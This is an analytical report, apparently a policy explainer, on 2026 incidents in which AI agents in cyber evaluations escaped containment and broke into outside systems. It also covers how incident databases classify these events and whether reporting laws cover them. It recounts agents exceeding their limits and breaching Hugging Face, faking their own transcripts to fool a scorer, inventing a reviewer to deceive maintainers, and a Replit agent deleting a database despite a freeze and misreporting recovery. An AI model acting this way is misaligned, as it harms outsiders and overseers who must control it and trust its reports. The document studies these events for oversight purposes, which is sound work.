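Most of the new rules concern scope. Internet access used to be the default in cyber tests, but AISI now requires its staff to justify it for each one. It is building controls that allow an agent some connections and block others, like those it already built for its other evaluations. It is also adding checks that a task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

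AISI wants containment that does not depend on "the model choosing not to test its boundaries". This differs substantially from ordinary rules of engagement, which rely on testers' willingness to obey them. Anthropic has also tightened the wording of its instructions, but those instructions work only if the agent follows them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security standards, would go further than AISI. According to *Policy Pulse*, it recommended on 22 July that environments for testing whether an exploit works have no outbound connection and no live credentials. It also advised testers to plan for the model as they would for a hostile insider, and to monitor whole sequences of actions, since each step of an escape can look harmless on its own. Developers are not yet obliged to follow this advice.

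AISI prefers selective access to keep its tests realistic. That aim is reasonable, but an agent could escape through any permitted connection, as OpenAI learned from the service that fetched software for its agents. Testers who only want agents to have the right tools can often install them beforehand. The case for live access is stronger when a test partly measures agents' ability to find things online.

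None of these changes involves asking outsiders for consent. An evaluator can't get consent from everyone on the internet, but it can make agreements with particular services. Under PTES, human testers are supposed to check hosting companies' terms and get separate permission where a provider requires it. An evaluator that wants its agents to use GitHub could likewise arrange approved accounts with GitHub in advance.

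Evaluators are also changing how they stop tests and report what went wrong. AISI is introducing live monitoring that can block an action outside the agent's scope. OpenAI plans to work on monitoring and stop conditions for outside tests, and to set up clearer procedures for notifying others about incidents. It also intends to convene national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to agree on shared practices. OpenAI is centralizing its internal incident response, which could help with the earlier problem of separate teams each knowing part of what happened.

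Notification was uneven in July and August. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after discovering its agents' behaviour. It notified GitHub before publishing its report and worked with the company to inform the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic eventually notified everyone affected by its four cases, but by then the January intrusion was at least seven months old. A delay of a few days mostly slows a developer's investigation, but the owner of a compromised system needs to know more urgently because stolen passwords keep working until somebody cancels them.

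## How incident databases and security standards classify these events

Hired testers use "attack" for a technique, but some security standards define it more strictly. The entry *attack* in NIST's online glossary collects four definitions from government documents, which differ on whether an attack must be malicious. Six of the documents define an attack as "Any kind of malicious activity" that attempts to collect, disrupt or destroy information or the systems that hold it. NIST's guide to securing industrial equipment requires neither malice nor harm. Under its definition, trying to "gain unauthorized access" to a system's services or information is enough, and so is trying to compromise the system.

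Other standards bodies are similarly split. IADC Lexicon's *Attack* reproduces the definition in ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for a widely used family of international security standards. That definition covers any attempt to "destroy, expose, alter, disable, steal or gain unauthorized access to" an asset, or to make unauthorized use of it. But CISA's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US government's cyber defence agency, defines an "active attack" as one that must come from "an intentional threat source".

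People who disagreed in July about what to call the intrusion into Hugging Face could therefore all have cited a standard. OpenAI's agents broke in to find out how their test was scored. That was an attack under the ISO definition, but under the stricter NIST definition it was one only if "malicious" includes knowingly breaking in for a purpose that isn't hostile. Even the broad definitions imply some purpose, because an attempt is deliberate. An agent that mistakes a stranger's server for part of its exercise is trying to get in, but arguably not without permission.

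It is much easier to show that something was an incident. NIST's *Computer Security Incident* gives several definitions. One, which NIST's main catalogue of security controls takes from a federal statute, covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its data without lawful authority, whether by exposing, altering or blocking access to them. It also covers actual or imminent breaches of the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. Open Risk Manual's *Cyber Incident*, a definition adapted from NIST's, adds "whether resulting from malicious activity or not".

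The accounting firm in the earlier example had an incident as soon as the agent got in. OpenAI also had one when its agents broke its rules by taking over its package service. OpenAI's term for the Hugging Face intrusion, "incident", was correct but left open whether it was an attack, because every successful attack is also an incident.

### Three cases for comparison

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected in September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into trying to break into roughly thirty organizations, and some of the attempts succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a human operator set instances of Claude to work in groups as if they were running penetration tests, and the AI did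 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. In a case that Anthropic had identified that June, people had still directed the operations. The agents in the later campaign had a great deal of autonomy, but the people who launched them wanted the break-ins.

In the second case, the dispute is about what an agent did with access its user had given it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and the project was under a "code and action freeze". The agent deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also produced fake data and wrongly told Lemkin that he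 could not undo the deletion, which delayed the recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said that backups existed, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

In the third case, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarizes a fuller report that followed on 3 November. In June, an engineer on the team that handles Binance's wallets downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September they interviewed a second engineer for an invented job, and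 the interviews ended with a coding test that contained malware (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026).

On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they emptied the first five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, then kept withdrawing other currencies for nearly four hours. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The hackers hijacked the AI tool and used it for one step of a theft that had taken months to prepare. As far as these accounts show, the tool did not choose a target or go beyond anyone's wishes on its own.

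### How the main schemes work

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is a scheme that the telecoms company Verizon uses in its research on data breaches. An analyst records the actor, the action, the asset (the system affected) and the attribute (whether the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability). VERIS has seven kinds of action, including hacking, error and misuse. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), a guideline that adapts VERIS for the Australian state, defines hacking as attempts "to intentionally access or harm information assets" without authorization by getting around security mechanisms. Error is "anything done (or left undone) incorrectly or inadvertently", including misconfigurations and malfunctions. Misuse means using entrusted access for something it was not meant for,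 with or without malice, and only a trusted party such as an employee or a supplier can commit it.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that intruders have used, such as logging in with stolen credentials. Its companion, ATLAS, covers techniques used against AI systems, including one that AISI's agent used when it planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. An analyst can match each step of an intrusion to a technique in either catalogue without knowing the motive, but ATT&CK describes the behaviour of adversaries. When the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, matched VERIS to ATT&CK, it left out VERIS's whole "Error" category because errors are not "intentionally malicious behavior by an adversary".

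Schemes made for AI define incidents by harm rather than by a breach of security. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's monitor collects news stories and classifies them automatically.

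The AI Incident Database, a public collection with human editors, groups reports into numbered incidents and lists who developed the AI system, who deployed it and who was harmed. It also accepts reports of near-harms. Some entries carry codes from the AI Risk Repository, which MIT researchers built to organize the many published lists of AI risks. Three of these codes describe the cause by recording whether it was mainly a human or an AI (entity), whether the outcome was intentional (intent), and whether the outcome came before or after deployment (timing).

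The table shows how each scheme classifies the four cases. An asterisk marks what a database recorded, and the other cells are based on each scheme's definitions and the published facts. The VERIS row is coded from the victim's point of view.

| Scheme | Hugging Face intrusion | Espionage through Claude | Replit deletion | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack", if it requires malice | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
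| "Attack" in ISO/IEC 27000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if read literally | Yes |
| "Incident" in NIST's glossary | Yes | Yes | Probably, since it broke a freeze | Yes |
| VERIS | External actor; hacking; servers; confidentiality and integrity | External actor; hacking; mostly confidentiality | Partner; misuse or error; server; availability and integrity | External actor; social, malware and hacking; people, computers and servers; confidentiality and integrity |
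| ATT&CK and ATLAS | The steps fit, but the adversary is unclear | The steps and the adversary fit | The deletion resembles a technique, but errors are out of scope | The steps and the adversary fit; ATLAS may cover the AI tool |
| OECD | AI incident* (two entries) | AI incident | AI incident* | AI incident, if the tool contributed to the loss |
| AI Incident Database | OpenAI as developer, deployer and harmed party; Hugging Face also harmed* | Anthropic as developer; the hackers as deployer* | Replit as developer and deployer; Lemkin, SaaStr and others harmed* | Binance harmed; the deployer could be Binance or the hackers |
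| MIT causes | AI; intent depends on whose goal counts; before deployment for the prototype, after it for GPT-5.6 Sol | Human; intentional; after deployment | AI; unintentional; after deployment* | Human; intentional; after deployment |

The espionage and the theft are easy to classify under these schemes, because somebody wanted the result and used AI to get it. The classifications differ most for the two cases in which an agent did something its operator had not wanted. The ISO definition is too broad because it does not require malice. It applies the word "unauthorized" to access and use, but not to "destroy". Read literally, it counts the Replit agent's destruction of Lemkin's database as an attack, but also an administrator's deliberate deletion of an old file.

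### Whose intent the record describes

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, on the Hugging Face intrusion, lists OpenAI as the deployer. The database's *GTG-1002* page, named after Anthropic's code name for a group of spies, lists that group as the deployer. The same field therefore covers a group that used Claude to break into its targets and a company whose agents broke into a target it had not chosen. Someone who counts entries by deployer without reading the summaries will miss this difference.

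One of the twelve reports attached to Incident 1604 is a New York Times article about two OpenAI employees who had warned top executives about security months earlier and, according to the newspaper, were ignored. This bears directly on whether OpenAI was careless, but none of the fields shown with the entry is designed to record it. One of those fields lists "implicated AI systems" and includes Hugging Face's own servers.

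MIT's intent code looks better suited to the problem, but the explanation of it in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the entry on Replit, is ambiguous. The code is described as recording whether the outcome was "expected or unexpected" in the pursuit of a goal, without specifying whose. The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore count as intentional, based on the agents' goal, or unintentional, based on OpenAI's.

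The Replit entry lists the AI as the main cause and marks the deletion as unintentional. The entity code could be read as showing whose goal counts, in which case "unintentional" would describe the AI's goal. But the label makes more sense as a description of what Lemkin and Replit wanted, since nobody has published good evidence of what the agent was trying to do when it ran the commands. Software assigned these codes, so they may not reflect a considered view of whose goal counts. The page for Incident 1604 shows no MIT codes.

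A record with two intent fields would avoid the confusion. The first would describe the people directing the agent, and the second would describe the agent itself, using the functional sense of intention. In the espionage case, both would be "intended". In the Hugging Face case, the first would be "unintended" and the second "intended". In the Replit case, the first would be "unintended" and the second "unknown". The first field has to describe whoever controls the agent at the time, because in the Binance theft the hackers were using a tool that Binance owned.

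VERIS also has a field for the actor's motive, which usually records a motive such as money or espionage. This works when the actor is a person or a gang. With an autonomous agent, the analyst first has to decide whether the actor is the software or the company running it, and the two may have had different motives.

### Several codes for one chain of events

VERIS lets an analyst record more than one action, so an event can be coded as both hacking and error. Deciding which people to record as actors is harder. *Threat Actors*, a page of the VERIS documentation (Thompson, 2014), gives the example of an employee whose mistake leaves an application open to attack. If someone else then breaks in, the employee does not count as an actor, because the mistake only contributed to the break-in.

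By that rule, Hugging Face's record would omit the OpenAI staff who ran the test without monitors and list an "external" actor who committed hacking. That is accurate and probably all a victim needs to improve its defences, but an attack by a criminal gang would get the same entry.

OpenAI was also a victim of its agents, but its record would look quite different from Hugging Face's. The agents worked inside the company and had a password for the package service. OpenAI's record would classify the notes they left each other there as misuse, their takeover of the service as hacking, and the weak network limits as an error. Verizon advises researchers to split an event with two victims into two linked entries, so that each leads to the right remedy. In its example, the first victim needs better protection against malware and the second needs stronger logins. Here, Hugging Face's entry would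 point to server security and OpenAI's to containment. This works well as long as the entries stay linked. If someone counts only the entries for outside hacking, the statistics will show the intrusion as an attack by strangers and omit the test that led to it.

The OECD's monitor also produced two entries, but by accident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, attributes "a cyberattack" to the AI system's malfunction and classes the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, attributes the breach to "malfunction and unauthorized use" and classes the harm mainly as damage to property. Both explanations are AI-generated, and each page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official view.

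The second classification of the harm seems better. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, is not critical in the way a power grid is, though many AI developers depend on it. Hugging Face also later listed five customer datasets, which makes the first entry's statement that "no customer data was stolen" hard to defend. More importantly, a researcher who counted entries would count this intrusion twice.

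"Malfunction" is an odd word for these events, because a machine malfunctions when it fails to do its job, and these agents were very good at breaking into computers. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) uses "malfunction and misuse", although the user had told the agent not to do what it did. The MIT codes place the same event under "Lack of capability or robustness", but the agent was evidently capable of deleting a database and may have lacked judgment instead.

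The AI Incident Database groups "variants", cases with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first one reported, which could prevent some double counting. Irregular argues that the disclosures after 30 July all concerned one underlying issue. Under the database's rule, disclosures involving different models would still be separate incidents, because Gemini and Claude are different AI systems even if the same misconfigured exercise sent both to a real company.

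### Attempts that failed

Near misses can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. On 28 September 2026, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had made "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" on the Library and Archives Canada website in May and June (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Transluce saw similarities with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

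The attempts were attacks under the ISO definition, which doesn't require success. NIST's definition of an incident would probably cover them too, as a breach of law or policy, and its definition of *intrusion* includes cases where an intruder "attempts to gain" access. But under Queensland's version of VERIS, an incident is confirmed only if somebody compromised or harmed an information asset. Under the OECD's definitions, the attempts could be at most a hazard.

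The OECD's hazard category at least includes failed attempts, such as the one by AISI's agent on a public software project. The monitor also covers events in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes a product, unrelated to the October theft, that lets AI agents trade on users' accounts without built-in loss limits. If near misses and risky product launches both count as hazards, the number of hazards will be a poor measure of how often agents tried to break into something.

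Incident databases depend on published reports, so most near misses probably never reach them. The attempts on the Canadian site did not become public for more than three months. A false homicide tip from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also had no visible effect. The model sent it on 18 July while making up and carrying out sample tasks on random webpages, and the police website marked it as spam, Ortutay reports. The public learned of it in October because Anthropic disclosed it.

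### Categories proposed since July

Some of the people closest to these events have suggested new categories. Willison's term "accidental cyberattack" describes both the technique and the operator's lack of intent, which is hard to do with the older schemes, though he soon applied it to cases that involved no hacking. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the intrusion "primarily as a security issue" and later as a result of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". It now groups the intrusion with other effects on outsiders, whether or not they involved a security breach.

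This category fits the false police tip better than "cyberattack" does. It also shifts attention from the break-in to the model's behaviour, and away from the decisions of the people who ran the test. "Misaligned" describes the agents' conduct accurately, but a database that listed misalignment as the only cause would not record the missing monitors or the restart on 7 July.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a newer database, sorts events by how much of the attack the AI carried out. It listed 289 reported cyberattacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. The AI assisted a human in 197 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran on its own in 25. The AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%). The database also grades the evidence that AI was involved, and 146 of the 289 cases count as confirmed.

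Part of that rise may come from better reporting, since the database counts published incidents. Its stated subject is attacks "where attackers used AI", which fits the espionage and the Binance theft. It fits the Hugging Face intrusion only if the attacker was OpenAI or the agents themselves. A high autonomy rating would not settle whether it fits, because the spies in the Anthropic case also left most of the work to their agents, which carried out break-ins the spies had requested.

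## Reporting laws and their exemptions for tests

A poorly chosen category in a database leads researchers to miscount, but in a reporting law it can keep the government from learning of an event. Three US states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost identical words. The definition probably does not cover the intrusion into Hugging Face.

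### One definition in three states

The three laws are California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They apply to developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

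- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changing or copying them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior"

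A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is "a cyberattack" or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

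None of the three laws defines "cyberattack", but the thresholds for death and damage matter far more than this omission. The missing definition hardly matters in a case like OpenAI's, because agents that break out of a sandbox have evaded their developer's control whether or not their next step is called a cyberattack.

California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only California's law was in force in July 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the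 Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois's law, SB 315.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, clause by clause

Three of the four categories are easy to rule out. The published accounts report no deaths or injuries, so it doesn't matter whether OpenAI lost control of its agents. The damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Hugging Face's chief executive requested $100 million worth of computing power, but that was not an estimate of the loss, and it is still a tenth of the threshold.

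The remaining category is deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, find uncertainty in every element of this category. They wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues later found that some agents had tried to falsify the record of what they did.

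This evidence strengthens the case for deception, but it may not be the kind the definition requires, which is deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they got past OpenAI's network controls mainly by exploiting software flaws. Scoring is arguably a kind of monitoring, since OpenAI uses the scores to learn what its models can do. On a stricter reading, the agents deceived OpenAI and subverted its controls, but didn't use the deception to subvert them.

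The exemption for evaluations probably doesn't cover the intrusion, because OpenAI ran ExploitGym to elicit hacking of a practice target, not deception of OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena also think the intrusion arguably falls outside the exemption.

They consider the last element, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements make a model more dangerous in some respect, and this intrusion fell far short of causing mass injury. But the agents took administrator-level control of several groups of machines at a company nobody had asked them to attack, and a regulator could reasonably infer that similar agents might do enormous damage elsewhere. The laws do not specify how large an increase must be to count as material.

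The intrusion therefore probably falls outside the definition, though a cautious developer would report it anyway. To know whether it must report, a developer also has to judge whether its agents were deceptive, which can take longer than the law allows. OpenAI published its technical report five weeks after its first announcement. Arnold and Llerena object that a law should not require a developer to have this information before reporting, because reporting is supposed to produce it.

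Even a mandatory report would contain little information. The state forms call for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and, in most cases, whether the developer was using the model internally. OpenAI could have filled one in without mentioning the warning signs of May and June.

### What the wording about evaluations exempts

SB 53's exemption for tests appears only in its deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. Some press accounts took it to be much broader. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". If a test agent had shut down a hospital's network and a patient had died, the developer would still have had to report a loss of control causing death. KQED may well be right that California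 did not require a report, but the main reason is that nobody was hurt.

The deception category also leaves out deception of anyone other than the model's developer, whether or not it happens in a test. In AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 invented a reviewer to deceive a software project's maintainers, so that deception does not count.

New York's original wording was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events that pointed to a risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user". That example fits the Hugging Face intrusion fairly well, but the legislature replaced the wording with California's definition four months before the intrusion.

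California may still learn of such an event from the summaries that large developers must send it, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement has no exception for tests, but a developer that has not assessed a risk has nothing to summarize. California's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident".

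### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not require deception or a billion dollars in damage.

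The intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, and the company rebuilt its machines, so the disruption was not irreversible. It is debatable whether losing private code and credentials is serious harm to property. The rights category could apply if the agents took personal data, which EU law protects as a fundamental right. That category fits Anthropic's test better, because Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all of a company's users.

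The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion covers every kind of harm, unlike the states' wording. The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had planned to test its agents in a simulation, but they left it.

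The exclusion might cover only some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of them ran on an unreleased prototype, which OpenAI could say was still in testing. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so the exclusion would not cover them if OpenAI had also released that model in Europe. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run, and later versions count as the same model. If the prototype came from the same run as a model already on sale, the Commission might not accept that it was still in testing.

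A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks and fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than anything in the Act's own definition. But a voluntary code cannot override the Act's exclusion, so the argument about the prototype would remain.

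American officials might benefit from a report to the European Commission because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with other countries by agreement.

### Duties that fall on the victim

Data-breach laws apply to whoever holds the data, whatever the intruder's motive. California requires a business to tell residents when an unauthorized person has acquired certain unencrypted personal information about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives organizations 72 hours to notify a regulator of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Its definition of a breach includes "accidental or unlawful" loss or disclosure. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

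Suppose the client list the agent copied from the accounting firm in the earlier example included Social Security numbers. The firm would have to write to its California clients, even though it did nothing to cause the test. The tester would have no such duty, because the data was not in its care. KQED notes that no law requires AI developers to make a comparable public disclosure.

A victim can only report a breach it knows about, and some victims in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing. The state AI laws direct developers to report to government agencies, which must keep the reports out of public records. The laws' reporting provisions do not require developers to tell the organization whose systems the agent entered. An intrusion can therefore go unreported by both the tester, because its agent hurt nobody, and the victim, because it never found out.

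### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several federal rules, and some would cover much more. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted in June, would give developers seven days to report a model that tries to evade human oversight, circumvent safeguards or "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges", even if nobody is hurt. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that Moran made this a separate bill because he thought it would attract more bipartisan support.

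The bill exempts behaviour in a test only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in production. On the third condition, OpenAI could cite its finding that the tendency fell sharply under its product's instructions. But GPT-5.6 Sol was in production use, and ExploitGym was not designed to elicit attacks on outsiders, so the exemption would probably not apply.

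Under this bill, the government might have heard from OpenAI before the intrusion. An internal team saw an agent getting forbidden internet access around 26 May, so a report would have been due around 2 June. Responders saw agents reaching other systems through the package service on 27 June, so a second report would have been due on 4 July. The agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. These deadlines assume that a team's knowledge counts as the company's, and that the Commerce Department had already designated OpenAI's models as covered.

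The bill also covers some near misses, including serious incidents that only a third party's conduct prevented. AISI's case might qualify because a human maintainer refused the agent's malicious code, but only if the code would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, has a much broader exemption. It would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models, to report certain incidents within 15 days and to obey emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security. The incidents include loss of control and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Developers would have to report any of these only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

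Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) note that the bill might not cover that intrusion. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The drafters presumably wrote the exemption with contained tests in mind.

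The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ends when an agent escapes. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined and doesn't require it to happen in a controlled environment. The exemption also limits the emergency powers, so the department might be unable to use them to order a shutdown if a test agent got into a power company's network. That would defeat much of the bill's purpose. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* promises incident reports and forensic records "so we actually learn from failures".

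The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on the same day, took the states' definition and removed the injury requirement from two categories. Any "loss of control" of a frontier model would be reportable within 72 hours. The wording about evaluations still applied only to deception. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified as a loss of control. The bill does not define that term, so OpenAI could reply that it was always able to stop its agents, but that reply is weak because for days it did not know where they were.

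*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the July version of the bill would have displaced the three state laws on incident reporting. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, had also wanted the bill to prescribe how developers contain their models, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. At the event where he discussed this, Hugging Face's policy manager, Ian Reynolds, asked for "better standardized disclosure".

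According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the Stop Rogue AI Act would direct NIST to write standards for identifying agents and keeping tamper-proof logs of their actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Tamper-proof logs would have helped in OpenAI's case, where agents faked parts of their own transcripts, but an organization could keep such logs without reporting what is in them.

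By early December 2026, none of these bills had become law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

| Rule | Closest category | Deadline | What a test setting exempts | Does it cover the Hugging Face intrusion? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Deceiving the developer | 15 days | Deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit | Unclear, probably not | In force |
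| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Deceiving the developer | 72 hours | The same | Unclear, probably not | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Harm to property or rights; cybersecurity breach under the code | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for a breach under the code | Everything before release | Arguable, mainly for the released model | In force; the code is voluntary |
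| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evading oversight or gaining unauthorized access | 7 days | Behaviour caused only by a test designed to elicit it, with further conditions | Probably | Not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | 15 days | Everything in structured testing | Probably not | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Loss of control | 72 hours | Deception that the evaluation was designed to elicit | Probably | Not law; since revised |
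| Stop Rogue AI Act | None | None | Not applicable | No | Not law |

### Should tests be exempt?

Cyber evaluations are supposed to produce break-ins, so a law that required a report for every solved ExploitGym task would overwhelm regulators with reports about tests that had gone as planned.

Exemptions may also encourage candid testing, because a developer that must report whatever a demanding test reveals has a reason to run easier tests. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that companies gain by skipping risk assessments or doing them badly if only an assessment can trigger a report and no law sets a minimum standard for assessments.

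These are good reasons to exempt what happens inside an exercise, but the first hardly applies once an agent reaches an outsider. Anthropic found only six runs with break-ins in its first search, and reporting those would not have overwhelmed anyone. The outsider also never agreed to the test's risks. And a government that hears of the first intrusion can warn other organizations before the next.

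The worry about candour is harder to dismiss, because a developer has to report only what it knows. A developer that had not searched its records as Anthropic did would have had less to report. Moran's bill addresses this by barring the use of a developer's report as evidence against it, while letting victims and prosecutors use facts they obtain independently. Regulators would learn more, but victims would lose a useful piece of evidence. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports. That could work for regulators studying trends, but it would not help an organization that needs to change its passwords, which would benefit more from a duty to notify victims directly.

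An exemption also needs a clear boundary, since any agent with internet access connects to other people's systems whenever it downloads a program. A practical rule would require the developer to report when an agent entered a system, or tried to, without the owner's permission, or when it deceived somebody outside the exercise. This would cover the intrusion into Hugging Face, AISI's failed attempt on the software project and the false tip to Philadelphia's police, but not ordinary downloads or attacks on practice machines. The developer could send a short notice at once and the details later, as Arnold and Llerena propose for cases where a full report would delay repairs. It would not have to establish what the agent believed or intended before sending the notice.

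## Investigations and lawsuits after the 2026 intrusions

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. In section 4 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (number 14409), he directed the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization".

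That wording probably does not reach an intrusion that nobody at the company intended. Someone who uses AI "to" access a computer intends that access, but OpenAI intended its agents to break into practice machines. The word "illegally" also means a prosecutor must still prove everything the hacking law requires, including intentional access without authorization. The order created no new offences, as the law firm Linklaters points out in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*.

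One of the order's examples is "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The word "unlawfully" limits this example in the same way that "illegally" limits the main instruction, although the example otherwise seems broader. OpenAI did employ agents, and they used stolen credentials to get further into Hugging Face's network, but the drafters presumably had thieves and spies in mind, not a developer that loses track of its own test.

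### No announced prosecution

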